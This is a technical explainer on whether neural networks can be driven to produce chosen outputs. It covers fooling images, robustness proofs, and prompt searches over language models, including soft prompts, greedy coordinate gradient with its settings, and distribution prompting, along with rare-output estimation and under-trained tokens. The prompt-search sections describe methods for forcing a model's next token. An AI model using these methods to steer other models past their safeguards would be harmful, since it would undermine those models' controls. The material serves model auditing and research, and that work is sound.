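An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Almost all of them look like static, and the classifier has to assign each one to one of ten digits, so some classes must contain noise. Nguyen and colleagues also showed that a search can find unrecognisable images for a chosen class, and that the network is nearly certain they belong to it.

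The linear pieces of a ReLU network offer a partial explanation. If we multiply all the pixel values by an ever larger number, the on/off pattern eventually stops changing. Every logit then changes linearly, and unless two classes tie for the highest slope, the probability of the class with the highest slope approaches 100%. Real pixel values are limited, but an image has so many of them that small effects add up. If changing each of the 150,528 pixel values of a typical ImageNet input by 0.1 raises a class's logit lead by 0.0001 per value, the total increase is about 15.

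Proofs of robustness do not cover these distant parts of a region. An MNIST proof with ε = 0.1 covers a box at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 dimensions, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of all possible images. An auditor also cannot simply extend the search to all natural images, because no short list of linear constraints separates a photograph of a lion from static.

One workaround is to put a second network, which generates realistic images from a few numbers, in front of the classifier and search over those numbers instead of the pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports a test of this kind, in which the generator slants a handwritten digit. Three tools solved all 72 cases, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so the classifier could still mislabel an unusual but natural digit outside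 that range.

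## Language models: finding a prompt that produces a chosen token

A linear program can find a feature vector that gives a chosen token the highest score, but a user can only enter text. For prompts longer than a token or two, no practical method can determine exactly whether any text makes the encoder produce such a vector.

### Why prompts are harder to search than images

Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a search over images can make small changes and measure their effect on the logits, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to try. Prompts up to a given length still produce only finitely many feature vectors, and a token's decision region can contain none of them.

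The five-class example shows this on a small scale. Suppose its classes are the tokens of a tiny language model whose encoder averages the weight vectors of the tokens in the prompt. No one-token prompt produces token 4, and even the prompt "4" produces token 1. Of the 25 two-token prompts, only "2 5" and "5 2" produce token 4, and both contain token 5, which the model can never output. The weight vectors of tokens 2 and 5 average to (0.15, 0.6), where token 4 has a logit of 0.63 and token 2 has 0.60.

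Exhaustive search is feasible for one-token prompts. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) needed one to four minutes on one graphics processor to try every token in one position with a 7-billion-parameter model. One such search covers all possible target tokens, since running the model on each prompt shows which token is most likely to come next. But with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which the paper gives for the Falcon models, trying every pair would take 45 to 180 days at that speed, and trying every triple would take over 8,000 years.

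*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ran into the same limit with reward models, which score responses instead of predicting tokens. It tested every one-token response, but for two- and three-token responses it used a heuristic that swaps tokens.

### Soft prompts

One way around the gaps is to drop the requirement that the input be text. A language model first looks up an input vector for each token, and the rest of the network works on those vectors. A soft prompt is a short list of vectors that need not belong to any token. The search works like gradient search on images:

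1. Fill the prompt with random vectors.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output is from the target.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to every number in the prompt.
4. Move the vectors a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

In the tiny model, a single soft vector, (0.3, 1), is enough to produce token 4, which has the highest logit at 1.1. Replacing this vector with the nearest token's vector, (0, 1), gives the prompt "2", which produces token 2 instead. A successful soft prompt therefore proves that some input puts the encoder's output in the region, but not that any text does.

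If no soft prompt of a given length produces the chosen token, no text of that length does either, because the token vectors are among the vectors a soft prompt can use. A failed gradient search doesn't prove that no soft prompt works, because the search might have succeeded from a different starting point.

### Swapping one token at a time

Hard prompts consist of real tokens. The usual search, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient to guess which swaps are worth trying. These are the steps with the settings that Bhargava and colleagues used:

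1. Start with random tokens.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the target's probability, and keep the best 128.
3. Make 768 copies of the prompt, each with one random swap from these lists.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the best.
5. Repeat 34 times.

This takes about 26,000 runs of the model, fewer than trying every token in Falcon's vocabulary once. The fourth step matters because the gradient-based estimates are reliable only for small changes and can be badly wrong for a change as large as swapping a token.

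The search can get stuck even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose we test every swap exactly in the tiny model and always choose the one that gives token 4 the best lead over its strongest rival. From "1 1", the search moves to "1 3" and then to "4 3". There, token 4 trails by only 0.18, but every further swap makes it trail by more. Nine of the 25 starting prompts, those without a 2 or a 5, end this way, and the other 16 succeed. Restarts help a lot here, because three random starts would all fail only about 5% of the time.

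When a prompt found as a sequence of tokens is written out as text, the tokeniser may split that text into different tokens, for example by merging two neighbouring tokens into one. A careful search would convert its result to text, tokenise it again and check that the chosen token is still the most likely next token.

### Ten tokens in front of a fixed text

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, made a chosen token the most probable next one. They built prompts of up to three tokens by repeatedly adding the best single token at the front. For longer prompts, they used the swap search.

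| Chosen token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's top 75 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

These models are now old, but the last row, which covers 616 cases, is still the most relevant to an auditor. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough to produce some of the least likely tokens, and among the successful cases, a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long the prompt had to be. A token's low probability in one context is therefore a poor guide to whether some other prompt can produce it.

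The 53.6% of cases that failed may include some tokens for which no suitable prompt of ten tokens exists and others for which the search missed one. The fixed passage also makes the task harder than it would be for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model can *ever* produce a token, because that auditor can choose the whole text. All the percentages are therefore lower bounds.

The same paper also proves a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer, the part of a network that passes information between positions. The fixed passage pushes the layer's output away from the desired vector, and each prompt token can offset at most a certain amount of that push. If the push exceeds k times that amount, no prompt of k tokens produces the desired vector. This doesn't prove that no prompt can produce a chosen token, because many vectors lead to the same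 token and a real model has many layers.

### Asking for a whole distribution

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that produce chosen probabilities for all tokens at once, a more demanding target than a single token. They tested GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B with prompts of five soft vectors or five tokens. Each search stopped after 500 rounds, or earlier if 20 rounds brought no improvement. They repeated each search from several random starts and kept the best result.

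They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical:

```
KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens v of  p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

Here p is the target distribution and q is the model's output distribution. If p puts all its probability on token t, the divergence reduces to −log q(t). With natural logarithms, any value below 0.69 then means that t has a probability above 50% and is the most likely token.

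Wang and colleagues made most of the targets from random logits, which they adjusted to give a chosen entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The chosen entropies covered this range in steps of 0.05.

Soft prompts came very close to target distributions with low entropy, such as those that put nearly all the probability on one token. The divergence between the model's output and the target then rose with entropy, peaked at moderate values and fell again near the maximum. All four models showed this pattern, and so did models with random, untrained weights, so training can't be the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect the network architecture or the softmax but leave the question open.

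Much of the pattern follows from counting. The divergence between a target with entropy H and a uniform output is exactly log V − H, so a model that can produce a nearly uniform output can come close to any target whose entropy is near the maximum. When the target's entropy is near zero, only one logit has to be much larger than the others. A target with intermediate entropy specifies thousands of unrelated logits, and the output layer has only d numbers to match them with.

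The other results fit this explanation. Targets of moderate entropy were easier when a few tokens held much of the probability, especially when one token stood out. Distributions produced by a language model were also easier, even after Wang and colleagues randomly reassigned the probabilities to different tokens, so the shape of the distribution matters as well as the choice of tokens.

Hard prompts generally did worse than soft ones, and prompts that mixed the two improved as the number of soft vectors rose. Hard prompts did better on 100 distributions that Llama3.2-1B had produced from random tokens than on random targets with the same entropy. For each of these 100 distributions, some token prompt reproduces it exactly, though that prompt may need more than five tokens, so any remaining error comes from the search or the length limit.

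### What counting rules out

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turn the finiteness of the input into a theorem. Suppose all the numbers in a soft prompt lie between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values that are less than ε apart. With m vectors of d numbers each, it can then produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. For a single next token, this is no restriction. Even if the model could distinguish only two values of each number, one vector with 1,000 entries would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, far more than any vocabulary has tokens. Counting alone therefore can't show that a token is out of reach.

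The theorem does restrict long outputs, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Meyer and colleagues tested this by searching for soft prompts that make a model write a given text exactly. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B and soft prompts of one to five vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length and then quickly began to fail. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew in proportion to the number of vectors. Across seven models, the simplest version of the theorem allowed texts 8 to 20 times as long as the book passages the search could reproduce. Accounting for the shape of the feature space and the unequal sizes of the regions reduced the ratio to between 5 and 11.

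Some of the target texts were strings of random tokens. To produce such a string, the model must score each token highest at its position, so every success shows that some input produces each token in the string. The strings used only part of the vocabulary, however, so these tests don't show whether any input produces the rarest tokens.

### How often random text produces a token

A model may rank a token first for some texts, but so rarely that nobody ever sees it happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how often this happens in three small models with one, two and four layers, each with 512 features and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew about 4.3 billion random texts from each of eight simple distributions, such as English words in random order, and counted how often each token ranked first. They then picked tokens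 that ranked first between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion, which at the lower end is about four of the 4.3 billion texts.

They tested methods for estimating these frequencies with only 65,536 runs of the model. In a random sample of that size, such a token almost never has the highest logit. The two best methods used gradients to favour texts that give the chosen token a high logit, then corrected for this bias by giving less weight to the texts they had favoured more. One method chose the token at each position independently and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time and did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

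A third method doesn't require a text that produces the token. It splits the feature vector of each ordinary text into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different texts, so n texts give n² artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that fall in the token's decision region. This method was less accurate than the gradient methods but more accurate than a simple extrapolation from the logits.

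Such estimates can work where a search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. The hash is designed to make finding an input for a chosen output infeasible, but the frequency of each output is easy to estimate because the hash behaves as if it were random. A failed prompt search is therefore weak evidence that no prompt produces the chosen token.

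### Tokens that models barely learn

Developers often build the tokeniser from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these tokens by examining the token vectors, then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that ask the model to repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

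| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens missed few cases. In OLMo, a model with public training data, this found 175 cases, while testing nearly the whole vocabulary found 191.

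The training rule explains what happens to these tokens. When token i is not the correct next token, a training step changes its weight vector by a small multiple of

−P(i | x) · x

where x is the current feature vector. A token that is never correct only ever receives pushes of this kind, so its vector drifts away from the features that the encoder usually produces. All such tokens receive similar pushes, which is why Land and Bartolo could recognise them by their shared direction.

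A vector like this can still be a corner of the convex hull. The feature vectors that make its token win are then far from those that ordinary text produces. GPT-2 seems to be an example. Grivas and colleagues found that every token in its smallest version has a feature vector that makes it win, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 and 67 barely trained tokens in two larger versions with the same vocabulary.

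A failed repetition test doesn't show that no prompt can produce the token. The test puts the rare token into the prompt, and the model may fail to recognise it there. In models with separate input and output vectors, a token that never appeared in training has an input vector that stayed near its starting value or shrank towards zero. Running a soft prompt search on the confirmed tokens would help to distinguish those the model can't produce from those it only fails to recognise.

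### What reaches the encoder during training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer makes learning harder because 95–99% of the gradient at the logits never reaches the encoder. In a training step, this gradient is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. The lost part is the part that the output layer's weight matrix, W, can't transmit.

The five-class example loses about as much. At x = (1, 3), with class 4 as the correct answer, the gradient at the logits is (0.277, 0.277, 0.000, −0.587, 0.034). The part that W transmits has 24% of this gradient's length, and the part it doesn't transmit has 97%. These add up to more than 100% because the parts are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up instead. By the same rule, when the lost part has 95–99% of the length, the surviving part still has 14–31%, which matches the similarity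 of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi measured between the full gradient and the surviving part.

It also doesn't affect a prompt search, because the part of the gradient that disappears corresponds to logit changes that no feature vector could produce with the current weights. The rest is the exact gradient for x.

The bottleneck seems to matter in training, where the weights can change too. Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same encoder but restricted the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest needed 700 million tokens of training text to match the narrowest after 11 billion. Narrowing the layer also limits what it can express, so this experiment can't separate that limit from the bottleneck's effect on training. Their toy language of repeated symbols separates them better, because the failures there can't come from that limit. The symbols also weren't especially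 rare, since each appeared about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary.

Neither experiment shows that rare tokens go unused because gradient is lost. One measurement suggests this, since the values for improbable tokens are noisier in the surviving part of the gradient than in the full gradient.

Godey and Artzi also write that with two or more features, the bottleneck does not affect greedy decoding in theory. This is consistent with the 13 translation models that have unargmaxable tokens, because the proof uses weights constructed for the purpose (the circle construction), while the scan tested the models' trained weights.

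### Are regions that are hard to find also hard to learn?

Nobody seems to have tested directly the conjecture by Grivas and colleagues that they are, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The converse is probably false, because a region that is easy to find can go unused if nothing in the training text requires it. Reflection search found GPT-2's regions almost immediately, yet models of the same family barely learned some tokens.

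The conjecture itself may also be wrong, because reflection search works on the final weights, while training moves the regions and the encoder's feature vectors at the same time. A region that is hard to find after training may have been wide when the encoder learned to reach it, or training may have moved the region towards the encoder's vectors.

A simple correlation wouldn't be enough to test the conjecture, because rare tokens tend to need more reflections and also give the encoder less to learn from. The three Chinese-to-English models from Edinburgh offer a way to hold frequency constant, because they differ only in their random seed and each token is equally common in the training data of all three. The search failed on far more tokens in the first model than in the other two, though every one of these tokens has a region. One could take the tokens that were hard only in the first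 model, feed all three models the same human translations, and count how often each model ranks those tokens first where they belong. If the conjecture is right, the first model should do so less often.
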